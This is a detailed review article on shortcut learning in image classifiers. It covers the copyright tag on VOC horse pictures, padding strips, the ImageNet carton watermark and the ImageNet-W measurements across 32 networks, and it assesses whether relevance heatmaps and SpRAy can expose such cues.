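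For horses, the ratio was 0.40 for the Fisher-vector classifier and 0.28 for the network, close to the averages over all 20 classes of about 0.43 and 0.30. Seven classes had a higher Fisher-vector ratio than horses. Boats had a ratio of 1.08 and aeroplanes 0.70, because the classifier relied heavily on water and sky. Someone using this ratio to look for problems would have investigated boats, aeroplanes and probably birds, but not horses, the one class with a copyright tag.

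One reason is that the ratio is an average over the class, and only about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag. For example, if the ratio were 1.0 for the tagged pictures and 0.25 for the others (both figures are invented), the average would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, which matches the published number. Another reason is that bounding boxes are rectangular, so the box around a horse that fills most of the frame may extend into the corner. Relevance on the tag then counts as relevance on the horse.

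The ratio also treats everything outside the box alike, so it can show that a classifier uses its surroundings but can't distinguish a tag from a hurdle or a meadow. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the boats and aeroplanes at length when they present the ratios, but they found the tag through the maps.

### The network's own artefact: padded borders

SpRAy's new finding was about the network, which had seemed to rely on the objects themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane maps. In one small cluster of pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders, in strips the researchers had added to make the pictures square. Aeroplanes in flight usually have clear sky around them, so repeating the edge pixels produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. The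 researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through the maps of all 20 classes by hand.

They tested the finding by making the pictures square in five other ways. They extended the picture with its own mirror image, cropped it to the largest possible square, or filled the added strips with sky blue, a single random colour or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, all five methods lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour or cropping did. In two pictures shown in detail, the blue strips raised the score slightly.

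Strips of a suitable plain colour also raised the aeroplane score on pictures without an aeroplane, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which have their strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, which have them at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: people point the camera upwards to photograph an aeroplane in the sky, so few rooftops or trees appear at the top and bottom of the picture.

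The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane. Its outside-inside ratio for this class was 0.09, the lowest of any class for either classifier, so the ratio again failed to reveal an artefact. But the researchers warn that a system using this network to watch the sky could produce many false detections.

The tag was already on the photographs when the organisers collected them, but the researchers added the padding strips when they prepared the data, so inspecting the original photographs would never have revealed the strips. Both artefacts were useful because they were simple patterns that appeared in a predictable place, and more often with one class than with the others.

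### Why did the two classifiers differ?

Lapuschkin and colleagues give three reasons why the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the copyright tag and the neural network did not: the classifier divides the image into eight areas, VOC 2007 is small and lacks variety, and the network was pretrained on ImageNet. All three are plausible, but the comparison wasn't designed to test their effects separately.

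Dividing the picture into areas favours cues that stay in one place, and the classifier's other cues fit this explanation. It relied on water at the bottom of boat pictures and plain sky in the top two quarters of aeroplane pictures. Retraining it on whole pictures, without the strips and quarters, would show whether it still relies on the tag, but neither the 2016 study nor the 2019 one reports such a test.

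The size of the dataset probably matters less than its make-up. A cue is more likely to go with a class by accident in a small collection, and Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that some VOC classes have few pictures and that certain labels often occur together. But if the organisers had collected ten times as many horse pictures from the same places, about a fifth would still have had the tag, and it would have been just as useful to a classifier. The carton watermark shows that such a cue can persist in a collection of more than a million pictures.

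The argument from ImageNet is that its classes overlap with those of VOC, since they include "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), "zebra" and several breeds of cat. A network that has learned these classes already has features that respond to horse-like animals, and fine-tuning mostly has to regroup them under the new labels. This may well be part of the explanation. The argument has limits, however, because the same network learned to use the padding, an artefact of its preparation for VOC, despite its ImageNet training.

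A more serious problem for all three explanations is that the two classifiers were trained on different pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier on VOC 2007 and the network on VOC 2012. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted tags only in VOC 2007 and do not report whether VOC 2012 has any. It may have none, because the tagged pictures all came from one horse-themed collection on the web, and the organisers may not have used it again. In that case, the network could not have learned this cue during fine-tuning, and its lack of response to the tag would not be evidence of a difference between networks and Fisher vectors.

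The classifiers also saw the pictures at different sizes. The Fisher-vector classifier works on pictures up to 480 pixels long, and the network on pictures shrunk to 256 pixels. In a photograph 500 pixels long, a tag 10 pixels high stays almost 10 pixels high for the Fisher-vector classifier but shrinks to about 5 for the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues use resolution to explain a difference on sheep. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool, which is hard to see in the smaller pictures, while the network relied on the animal's outline. The same reasoning could apply to small text.

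Cropping could even have removed the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe giving the network only the central 227 × 227 pixels of the 256 × 256 square, which removes 14 or 15 pixels on each side. In a portrait photograph that was originally 500 pixels high, the crop removes roughly the bottom 28 pixels, where a one-line tag could easily fit. Erasing the tag would then leave the network's score unchanged because the tag was never in the input. In a landscape photograph, the bottom of the square is padding, so the crop would remove at most part of the tag.

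*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* applies the same reasoning to the domain names and timestamps on ImageNet's carton pictures. Networks are unlikely to rely on them, because the usual centre crop removes the corner where they appear.

A fair comparison would require training both classifiers on VOC 2007, at similar resolution and with the corners of the pictures intact. Without that comparison, we can conclude from the horse pictures that this network did not need the tag, but not that its architecture was the reason.

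### Neural networks that respond to the horse tag

The widely cited case is about a Fisher-vector classifier, but several later papers that used the VOC horse pictures found neural networks that had also learned the copyright tag.

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) gives the clearest example. It trained VGG16, a widely used neural network, on VOC 2007. To measure how certain relevance maps are, it used Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Sampling from these ranges many times gives many slightly different networks, and LRP produces a relevance map for each. The paper then took the 5th percentile at each pixel, which is the value that 95% of the maps exceed. A pixel that is still bright on the resulting map counts as evidence for the class in nearly all the sampled networks. In a horse picture with a tag in the bottom-left corner,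 the tag was still highly relevant on this map.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the analysis on two horse pictures from VOC 2007. The tag was again highly relevant on the 5th-percentile maps. A variant of the method that marks only highly certain evidence picked out the tag in one picture and the rider in the other.

This result weakens the idea that the division into eight areas is necessary for a classifier to rely on the tag, since VGG16 has no such division. It also suggests that the training pictures matter more than the type of classifier. VGG16 was trained on the pictures with the tag and came to rely on it, while the Caffe network was trained on VOC 2012 and did not. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

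*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) reports a similar result for a classifier trained on VOC 2007. The classifier's explanations for horse pictures centred on the tag. After users marked the tag as irrelevant and the classifier was trained again with this feedback, its explanations no longer highlighted the corner.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) used a different task, anomaly detection. Its model, FCDD, learns what normal pictures look like and produces a heatmap of anything unusual. The researchers used ImageNet pictures as the normal ones and VOC horses as the anomalies, so an ideal heatmap would highlight the horses. Some heatmaps highlighted watermarks in the corner, and others highlighted the bars that horses were jumping over and the fences around them. The researchers explain that these features separated the two sets well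 during training, and that the model had no information indicating that they would be undesirable later.

The FCDD result differs slightly from the others because the model had to tell VOC horses from ImageNet pictures rather than from other VOC pictures. ImageNet also contains horses, and if the researchers left them among the normal pictures, a horse was a weaker sign of an anomaly than a tag or a show-jumping fence. The setup may therefore have encouraged the model to use the tag more than an ordinary classifier would.

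There is less evidence about neural networks than about Fisher vectors. For neural networks it consists mainly of heatmaps for a few pictures, while for Fisher vectors there are also edited photographs, a comparison of recall and a clustering of the whole class. This is enough to show that the tag can influence neural networks, but not how much their scores on horses depend on it.

### The claim that deep networks ignore copyright text

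Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2016 that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context, even where the context would help. In their view, this is because the networks' higher accuracy makes context unnecessary, and because training on many classes at once favours combinations of natural image features over lower-level ones such as copyright text.

They also had some evidence from ImageNet, where they computed relevance maps for three networks on the validation images and found that GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate of the three, used the least context. It was reasonable to expect the trend to continue as networks improved.

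The conclusion did not hold on ImageNet, at least for text, since greater depth and many classes did not lead networks there to ignore it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* found that a VGG16 trained on ImageNet uses features of the Chinese-character watermarks to predict "carton". Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50 does too, although it is much deeper than any of the networks in the 2016 study.

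The 2016 study was unlikely to discover this because its ImageNet maps were made from validation images, which lack the carton watermark. A relevance map can only highlight what is in the image, so the carton maps would have looked normal even if all three networks had relied on the watermark.

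## How was the watermark in the ImageNet carton class found?

Two groups of researchers, three years apart, each described the carton watermark as their own finding. The earlier description is in the appendix of *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a December 2019 preprint by Anders, Marinč and colleagues. They ran SpRAy, which groups the relevance maps of a class, on ImageNet. The preprint later became *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, published in a journal in 2022.

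### A search through a thousand classes

Anders and colleagues downloaded a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet and used LRP to compute a relevance map of each training picture, about 1,300 per class, for its correct class. They kept the maps at their full size of 224 × 224 pixels instead of shrinking them to a 20 × 20 grid, and linked each map to its 10 nearest neighbours. They chose 10 over the 8 given by the VOC study's logarithm rule because smaller numbers split the maps into too many small groups.

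They also tried comparing maps while ignoring the position and rotation of shapes. This grouped some pictures of ring-neck snakes by the head and the bright neck, but they found such groups hard to interpret in general and went back to comparing maps pixel by pixel.

A person can look at the eigenvalues of 20 VOC classes one by one, but hardly those of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when the maps of a class form tight groups that lie far apart. If x_i is the position of map i along the line that separates the groups best, μ_k the average of group k and μ the overall average, the score is

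J = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)² / Σ_k Σ_{i in k} (x_i − μ_k)²

Suppose one group has maps at 0 and 2 and another has maps at 8 and 10. The group averages are 1 and 9 and the overall average is 5, so J = (16 + 16) / 4 = 8. If the groups overlap, with one at 0 and 6 and the other at 4 and 10, J is 8/36, or about 0.22.

Each class's score is the average over every number of groups from 2 to 30. "Laptop" came first with 4.77, because many of its pictures are renderings of the same computer from the same angle. "Stethoscope" was second with 1.28, and "sliding door" came last with 0.41. "Carton" is not among the seven highest classes that the preprint lists, so someone who checked only those would have missed the watermark.

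The artefacts that Anders and colleagues describe in the two versions of the paper include the following:

| Kind | Class | What the network responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a small tag at the bottom right |
| Text | Garbage truck | Yellow copyright tag at the bottom left |
| Border and text | Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark |
| Image editing | Stole | Digitally rounded corners |
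| Image editing | Jigsaw puzzle | Pasted pattern of puzzle pieces, in at least three variants |
| Image editing | Stethoscope | Padding at the top and bottom |
| Repeated picture | Laptop | The same rendered computer |
| Other object | Stole | Wooden mannequin head |
| Other object | Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

Text marks are only a small part of the list. The stethoscope padding resembles the strips that misled the VOC network, but it was already in the original pictures, not added by the researchers.

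### The marks on the carton pictures

The 2019 appendix describes the central characters as barely visible. The small orange tag at the bottom right appears on many carton pictures. Both marks had positive relevance for "carton" in VGG16, in the similar VGG19, and in DenseNet-121, which has a rather different design. This suggests that the cue came from the training pictures rather than a quirk of one network.

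The tag is in Latin letters, and the later version of the paper calls it the "alibaba watermark", presumably after the Chinese online marketplace. It is a weaker clue than the central text because it also appears in many other classes and cropping often removes it. When Anders and colleagues added it to validation images, accuracy changed only slightly.

Li and colleagues found that the central text names carton factories and people to contact, so its wording varies from picture to picture, unlike the pasted jigsaw pattern, whose variants are nearly identical down to the pixel. A network that uses the carton watermark must therefore respond to something these texts share, such as the look of pale Chinese characters.

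### Two claims of discovery

Li and colleagues posted *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* in December 2022 and presented it at the CVPR conference in 2023. They call the watermark "a shortcut we discovered" and label it "newly found" in a figure. They cite neither Anders nor Lapuschkin, so they may not have known about the earlier work.

Anders and colleagues have the better claim to the discovery, since their 2019 appendix identifies the class and the central text and shows that three networks rely on it. Li and colleagues later explained what the text means, reported that it is missing from the validation pictures, and built a test set that made the effect easy to measure in other people's models. They also identified the carton class with a different heatmap method and a different network, ResNet-50, which is useful confirmation if they worked independently.

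Later papers credit the finding differently. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* treats the watermark as a known example and cites only Anders and colleagues, while *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) cites both papers. Klaus-Robert Müller co-authored both later papers and the 2019 preprint, so these citations do not show how widely other groups knew about the earlier finding.

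### Why the watermark is harder to see than the horse tag

The horse tag sits in a corner, where a bright spot on a relevance map stands out, but the carton watermark lies over the box. Sellers usually put the product in the middle of the picture and the text over it, so we would expect the map to be bright there whether the network recognises the box or the text. Someone who did not know about the watermark could easily take this as a sign that the network works properly.

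Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of a network's last convolutional layer according to their influence on the class score. In ResNet-50 this layer divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 7 × 7 cells of 32 × 32 pixels, each large enough to hold a character and the cardboard behind it. LRP maps are finer and can follow single strokes, but this helps only partly. Anders and colleagues noticed that the VGG maps concentrate on edges anyway, and cardboard boxes have many edges.

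The outside-inside ratio from the VOC study would be no help at all here, because the text lies inside the carton's bounding box.

### Adding the watermark to other pictures

Pictures without a box can help tell the two explanations apart. If a network relies on the text, adding Chinese text to a picture of a goldfish should raise the carton score, but if it relies on the shape of the box, the score should not rise.

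Anders and colleagues ran a version of this test in the later version of their paper. They fine-tuned VGG16 on 100 ImageNet classes, then added the Chinese characters to all the validation pictures of those classes, which made the network less accurate. Networks that had been fine-tuned with the characters on pictures of every class were much more accurate on the marked pictures. But the drop may come partly from the text hiding the object, and training on marked pictures would help with that too.

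Changes in the predicted class from something else to "carton" are more specific evidence. Li and colleagues show this change for an image of a pencil sharpener as well as for the goldfish. The added text was the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, which is unrelated to factories. They concluded that the presence of such a watermark matters, not its wording.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* tested watermarks on "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe", the classes for which VGG16 had "carton" among its top three guesses on at least 10% of the validation pictures. Adding one of three Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from these classes lowered accuracy over the five classes, including "carton", from about 82% to 76%. If the test used all 250 validation pictures, that is about 15 more errors among 50 marked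 pictures, so the watermarks may have caused errors on roughly three in ten.

If the watermark did its damage by hiding the object, text in any script should do similar damage. Bykov and colleagues added Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals in the same font size, and the class scores of 20 networks responded much more strongly to the Chinese characters.

The reverse test, erasing the mark, is harder for cartons than for horses because it requires reconstructing the cardboard beneath the text. Anders and colleagues erased artefacts in 2019, but they used validation images, which include no marked cartons, and chose the classes "stole", "jigsaw puzzle" and "mountain bike".

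### Can a heatmap reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

The horse tag and the carton watermark are often cited as proof that heatmaps can expose hidden shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) doubted this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and tested it on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. Post hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, are computed after a network has been trained.

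They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset they gave one class an artificial cue, which was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network really relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to the marked class j:

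score = P(prediction with cue = j | prediction without cue ≠ j)

This score is the goldfish test expressed as a probability. If adding a tag to 100 such X-rays changes 90 predictions to the marked class, the score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and those below 0.1 counted as normal. Adebayo and colleagues thus used added marks as the standard for judging heatmaps.

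They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. An ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. For bone age, two of the four heatmap methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Simple gradient | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged pictures, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 |
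| Normal network, tagged pictures, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Network that relies on the tag against normal network, untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row supports heatmaps because they highlight the tag when the network uses it, but the second row is more worrying because they also highlight it when the network does not. For dog breeds, the simple gradient came closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Text has strong edges, so a method that favours edges may highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it.

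Anders and colleagues also found that real artefacts highlighted on a map can have little effect on a classifier's output. Their maps consistently highlighted the yellow tag on garbage trucks, yet in the later version, adding the tag to validation pictures barely affected accuracy. Adding the mountain-bike border to 2,000 pictures of other classes raised the probability of "mountain bike" by only 0.0001 on average, while the strongest jigsaw pattern raised the probability of "jigsaw puzzle" by 0.95. They suggest that the border has little effect because pictures in several other classes have similar ones. A highlighted feature therefore still needs to be tested to see whether it affects the classifier.

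The claim about unknown cues is based on the third row of the table. Adebayo and colleagues assume that someone who does not know the cue can only look at pictures without it, and ask whether the maps would still look suspicious. With Guided Backprop, the two networks' maps were very similar, so nothing would seem wrong. With the simple gradient, the similarity was only 0.37, but the difference would be hard to interpret without a normal network for comparison, which developers rarely have.

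They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Among those who did not know, the median rating for a classifier with a planted shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations apparently made people more careful, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among those who knew, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen in advance, so it cannot help with a cue that nobody has thought of.

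### Replies to the objection

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses this dispute. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, which nearly reverses the title of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues.

The proposal there is a single score that works for every type of explanation when the cue is unknown. This addresses a weakness in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, who judged heatmaps by visual similarity and the other explanations by a statistical test, so the results are hard to compare.

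A more practical reply is that people need not look only at clean pictures. They can compute maps for all the training pictures of a class without knowing about a cue, and some of those pictures will contain it. Adebayo and colleagues themselves advise using pictures that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class it goes with. SpRAy does both without anyone having to suspect a cue first, and it found the carton watermark, which the researchers had not planted.

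SpRAy does not always work, however. Anders and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, using colour as an artificial cue for one digit at a time. It pointed to most of the cues but showed nothing for one digit, even though the network often mistook coloured pictures of other digits for that one. They also checked 103 ImageNet classes by hand for suspicious cues. The separability score was a good guide to which of the 20 highest-scoring classes had such cues, but it did little better than chance among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones.

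Looking inside the network also helps when the text overlaps the box. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) passes relevance back through one filter at a time, where a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across the picture. An ordinary map for ImageNet's "safe" class highlighted a horizontal band across the centre, where a watermark lay. The researchers identified the filters responsible and found several other classes that use them, which suggests that the filters detect something other than safes. Switching off the 20 most relevant of these filters showed that they helped the network recognise safes but were not decisive.

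*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* applies a related idea to cartons. Its method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the activations of one layer into several subspaces, or sets of directions, and calculates a separate relevance for each:

R_k = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

Here a holds the activations, c holds each unit's relevance divided by its activation, and U_k gives the directions of subspace k. Suppose two units have activations 3 and 1 and relevances 3 and 2, so that c is (1, 2). If each unit is its own subspace, the relevances stay 3 and 2. If the subspaces are the two diagonal directions instead, the relevances become 6 and −1. The total is 5 either way, so the choice of directions changes only how the score is divided.

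DRSA searches for directions that give each subspace very high relevance on some images, without leaving any subspace with very little relevance. Each subspace has its own heatmap, and these add up to the ordinary heatmap. Where a watermark character overlaps the box, one heatmap can show the text and another the cardboard.

The researchers divided a middle layer of VGG16 into four subspaces for "carton", and one of them clearly captured the watermark's Chinese characters. They used that subspace's relevance to separate carton pictures with the watermark from those without it. The AUROC was 0.909, which means that a random watermarked picture scored higher than a random unwatermarked one about 91% of the time. The best of four SpRAy clusters reached 0.842. The researchers expect their method to have a larger advantage for cues whose position varies between pictures.

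The researchers already knew about the watermark and needed labels for it to calculate the AUROC, so this comparison is not a test on an unknown cue. A person also has to look at the four maps and recognise that one shows something other than a box, which is easier for someone who has read about the carton class.

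## How much does an added watermark change ImageNet predictions?

Li and colleagues compared the predictions of 32 trained networks on ImageNet's validation pictures with and without a watermark, using ImageNet-W, which has the watermark on every validation picture. The original validation pictures of cartons lack the watermark, so they can't be used alone to measure its effect. Heatmaps of marked carton pictures show where a network finds its evidence, but not how many predictions depend on the text.

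### How ImageNet-W is made

The added text is 捷径捷径捷径, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, in white at about 50% opacity. It starts 1% of the way across the image and 40% of the way down. Most networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels, for which the font size is 36 pixels. The text is then about 216 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the image, and sits roughly 90 to 126 pixels from the top. The font size grows in proportion for larger images, to 62 pixels for a 384-pixel image and 84 for a 518-pixel one.

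The watermark band takes up about 15% of the picture, but the strokes cover much less because the typeface is extra-light. The strokes are also semi-transparent. At an opacity of one half, white text turns a pixel of brightness x (0 for black, 1 for white) into 0.5 + 0.5x, so a black pixel becomes mid-grey and a white pixel stays white. The strength of the cue therefore varies from picture to picture, because the same text is obvious on a dark stove but invisible on the white background of a catalogue photograph.

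The central position imitates the watermarks on the training cartons, but other details differ. The code that Li and colleagues published adds the text after resizing and cropping the picture, just before the network receives it, so the text is never blurred or cut off as a watermark on a training picture can be. It is hard to say in which direction this changes the results, because a sharper mark is easier to detect but looks less like the ones in the training pictures.

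### Three measures of the effect

The IN-W Gap is the change in top-1 accuracy over all the classes:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the original validation pictures

ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of the original pictures and 49.4% of the watermarked ones. Its IN-W Gap is therefore −26.7 points, or about 13,350 fewer correct predictions out of 50,000.

The Carton Gap is the same difference for the 50 carton pictures alone. The added text raises ResNet-50's accuracy on these pictures from 48% to 88%, which is 20 more correct pictures and a Carton Gap of +40. Before Li and colleagues added the text, the network mistook some of these boxes for a cradle, a paper towel, a printer, a wooden spoon and a modem.

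A gap near zero on any measure means that a network relies little on the watermark text. Li and colleagues advise against reporting accuracy on ImageNet-W alone, because a network that did better with the text than without it would also be relying on it.

The third measure uses the probabilities behind the predictions. For each picture, a network gives every class a probability, and the 1,000 probabilities add up to 1. The change in carton probability, ΔP, is the rise in the probability of "carton" averaged over the N pictures:

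ΔP = (1/N) Σ_i [p_carton(x′_i) − p_carton(x_i)]

Here x_i is a picture and x′_i is the same picture with the text added. Without the text, ResNet-50 gives "carton" an average probability of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% we'd expect for one class in a thousand. With the text it gives 7.63%, so ΔP is +7.56 points. Li and colleagues also calculate ΔP for the carton pictures alone and get +42.46 points.

P(ŷ = carton) must be an average of probabilities here, though the notation could also stand for the share of pictures that the network classifies as cartons. A share of 50 pictures is always a multiple of two percentage points, and 42.46 isn't. This average doesn't show how many predictions changed.

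The three measures respond to different things. Suppose a test set had only these four pictures (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Prediction without text | Prediction with text | Rise in carton probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | Goldfish | Carton | 0.60 |
| Teapot | Teapot | Vase | 0.04 |
| Hen | Hen | Hen | 0.03 |
| Carton | Printer | Carton | 0.50 |

Accuracy falls from three out of four to two out of four, so the IN-W Gap is −25 points. The Carton Gap is +100 and ΔP is about +29. The errors on the goldfish and the teapot count equally in the IN-W Gap, although only the goldfish was classified as a carton. The teapot may have been misclassified because the text covered its spout.

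### Results for 32 networks

The table below includes four kinds of network. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, which look for small patterns across the picture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to each other. MAE (masked autoencoder) is a ViT that first learns to fill in missing patches of pictures and then trains on the ImageNet labels. CLIP learns from web pictures with captions and classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet labels. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private collection, and others trained copies on LAION, a public one. The last four networks in the table all have the "large" ViT size.

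| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap | ΔP, all pictures | Carton Gap | ΔP, carton pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 | +42.46 |
| RegNet (RG-32gf) | 80.8 | −14.1 | +3.74 | +32 | +33.43 |
| ViT, ordinary training | 79.6 | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 | +32.57 |
| ViT, MAE | 85.9 | −4.4 | +0.50 | +22 | +22.70 |
| CLIP, original data | 76.5 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 | +1.75 |
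| CLIP, LAION-400M | 72.7 | −4.9 | +0.03 | +12 | +13.76 |
| Published average | 78.6 | −10.7 | +1.74 | +26.7 | +27.96 |

All 32 networks were less accurate overall on the watermarked images but more accurate on the watermarked cartons. The smallest drop in accuracy was 3.1 points, for a very large ViT pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. That model still had a Carton Gap of +18.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues give −10.7 as the average for all 32 networks, but the 32 gaps listed in their paper average −9.1, with a median of −6.5. The average also depends on which networks are included, because nine of the 32 lost 14 points or more, and seven of those are versions of ResNet-50 with different training recipes. None of the other 23 lost more than 8.7 points. A typical network in the study is therefore affected far less than ResNet-50, the network whose result people usually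 quote.

All nine badly affected networks learned only from ImageNet-1k images or restyled copies of them. A close relative of ResNet-50 pretrained on the larger, 21,000-class version of ImageNet lost only 8.6 points. This suggests that more varied training images help, but some networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone also lost little, such as the ViTs with ordinary training and MAE.

The training method matters even when the architecture and training images stay the same. Of three versions of one mid-sized ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k, the one with ordinary training lost 6.7 points, the MAE version lost 4.6, and the MoCo v3 version lost 16.0. MoCo v3 trains a network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and only the last layer then learns the classes. A ResNet-50 trained this way lost 20.7 points and had a Carton Gap of +44. Its earlier layers were trained without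 the label "carton", so they must have learned to represent watermark text because it helps to tell pictures apart, and the last layer only had to connect that existing feature to the class.

The largest Carton Gap, +52, belongs to a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which every picture has the texture of a painting. This training is meant to make a network rely less on texture and more on shape, but Li and colleagues found that the watermark's outlines survive the restyling and sometimes stand out more. Training a network to favour the object over its background doesn't help either, since the text lies on the object. RobustViT, a ViT fine-tuned this way, lost 7.3 points, slightly more than the 6.7 lost by the network it started from.

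Li and colleagues report two different IN-W Gaps for each of three ResNet-50 variants, so those figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The variant trained on blends of two images has a gap of −18.6 in one place and −12.3 in another, although its ordinary accuracy and Carton Gap are the same in both. The IN-W Gap for the standard ResNet-50 is the same throughout.

### A second test set, and the size of the carton sample

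Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a later set with ten pictures per class that other researchers built to imitate the original validation set. For each of the 26 networks tested on both sets, the two IN-W Gaps differed by at most 2.5 points. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points, the large ViT with ordinary training lost 7.4, and the two CLIP networks in the table lost 5.3 and 5.9. The loss of accuracy is therefore not specific to the original 50,000 pictures. But the second test used the same networks and added text, so it can't show why accuracy fell.

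The Carton Gaps didn't carry over to the new set nearly as well. That set has ten carton pictures, so each one accounts for ten points, and ResNet-50's gap of +70 is seven pictures. One ViT's gap rose from +24 on the original set to +60 on the new one, while the gaps for both CLIP networks in the table fell from +12 to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the zeros to the small number of pictures and note that the average carton probability on those pictures still rose, by 4.2 and 9.4 points.

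The original Carton Gap is also based on few pictures. CLIP's +12 is a net gain of only six of the fifty. If the text had no effect and each changed prediction were equally likely to go either way, a result as lopsided as six gains and no losses would happen about 3% of the time. Seven gains and one loss would also give +12, and a result that lopsided would happen about 7% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain ResNet-50's gain of twenty pictures, but a gap of +6 or +8, which two of the networks had, is weak evidence that the text has an effect.

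In another part of the study, Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The IN-W Gap hardly changed, from −26.6 to −25.4, but the Carton Gap fell from +40 to +30. The retraining was not aimed at the watermark, so this drop, which amounts to five cartons, was more or less accidental.

The Carton Gap is also limited by how many cartons a network already recognises. A network that recognises 90% of them can gain at most ten points, however strongly it responds to the text, while ResNet-50 could have gained 52. The average carton probability on carton pictures avoids part of this problem, because it can rise even when the prediction stays the same. The two CLIP networks have the same Carton Gap, but the text raised this probability by 13.8 points in the network trained on LAION and by only 1.8 points in the original. The six extra pictures in the original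 were therefore probably close to being classified as cartons already.

Li and colleagues include CLIP among the networks that use the shortcut. They found watermarked images of cartons in LAION, and they suggest that CLIP learned the shortcut from such images in its training data. This is reasonable for the copy trained on LAION, but the LAION images are weak evidence about the original CLIP, which was trained on a different dataset.

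### Does the wording matter?

To test their conclusion that the cue is the presence of the watermark and not its content, Li and colleagues tried six other texts on ResNet-50:

| Added text | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times (as in ImageNet-W) | −26.64 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
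| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | −6.12 | +22 |
| Latin letters a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |

The claim is well supported if "content" refers to the meaning of the text. Five of the texts mean "shortcut", yet their effects range from −2.7 to −26.6 points. Training on ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn what any of them means.

The size of the drop depends on the watermark's text. In the table, two Chinese texts of six characters each, in the same place and size, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by different amounts. The ImageNet-W phrase, which is 捷径 repeated three times, lowered it by 26.6 points, and the numerals one to six lowered it by 6.1. Li and colleagues think the shapes explain the difference, since the numerals are much simpler. The phrase has 57 strokes and the numerals have 19. They also say the effect is stronger when the text looks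 more like the watermarks on the training cartons. This fits the Korean result, because Korean writing also packs several strokes into each square block. So the cue seems to be a row of dense, square characters.

Bykov and colleagues found a preference for Chinese writing across 20 networks, so the evidence doesn't rest on ResNet-50 alone. They placed each text at a random position in the picture. The preference therefore doesn't depend on text running across the centre.

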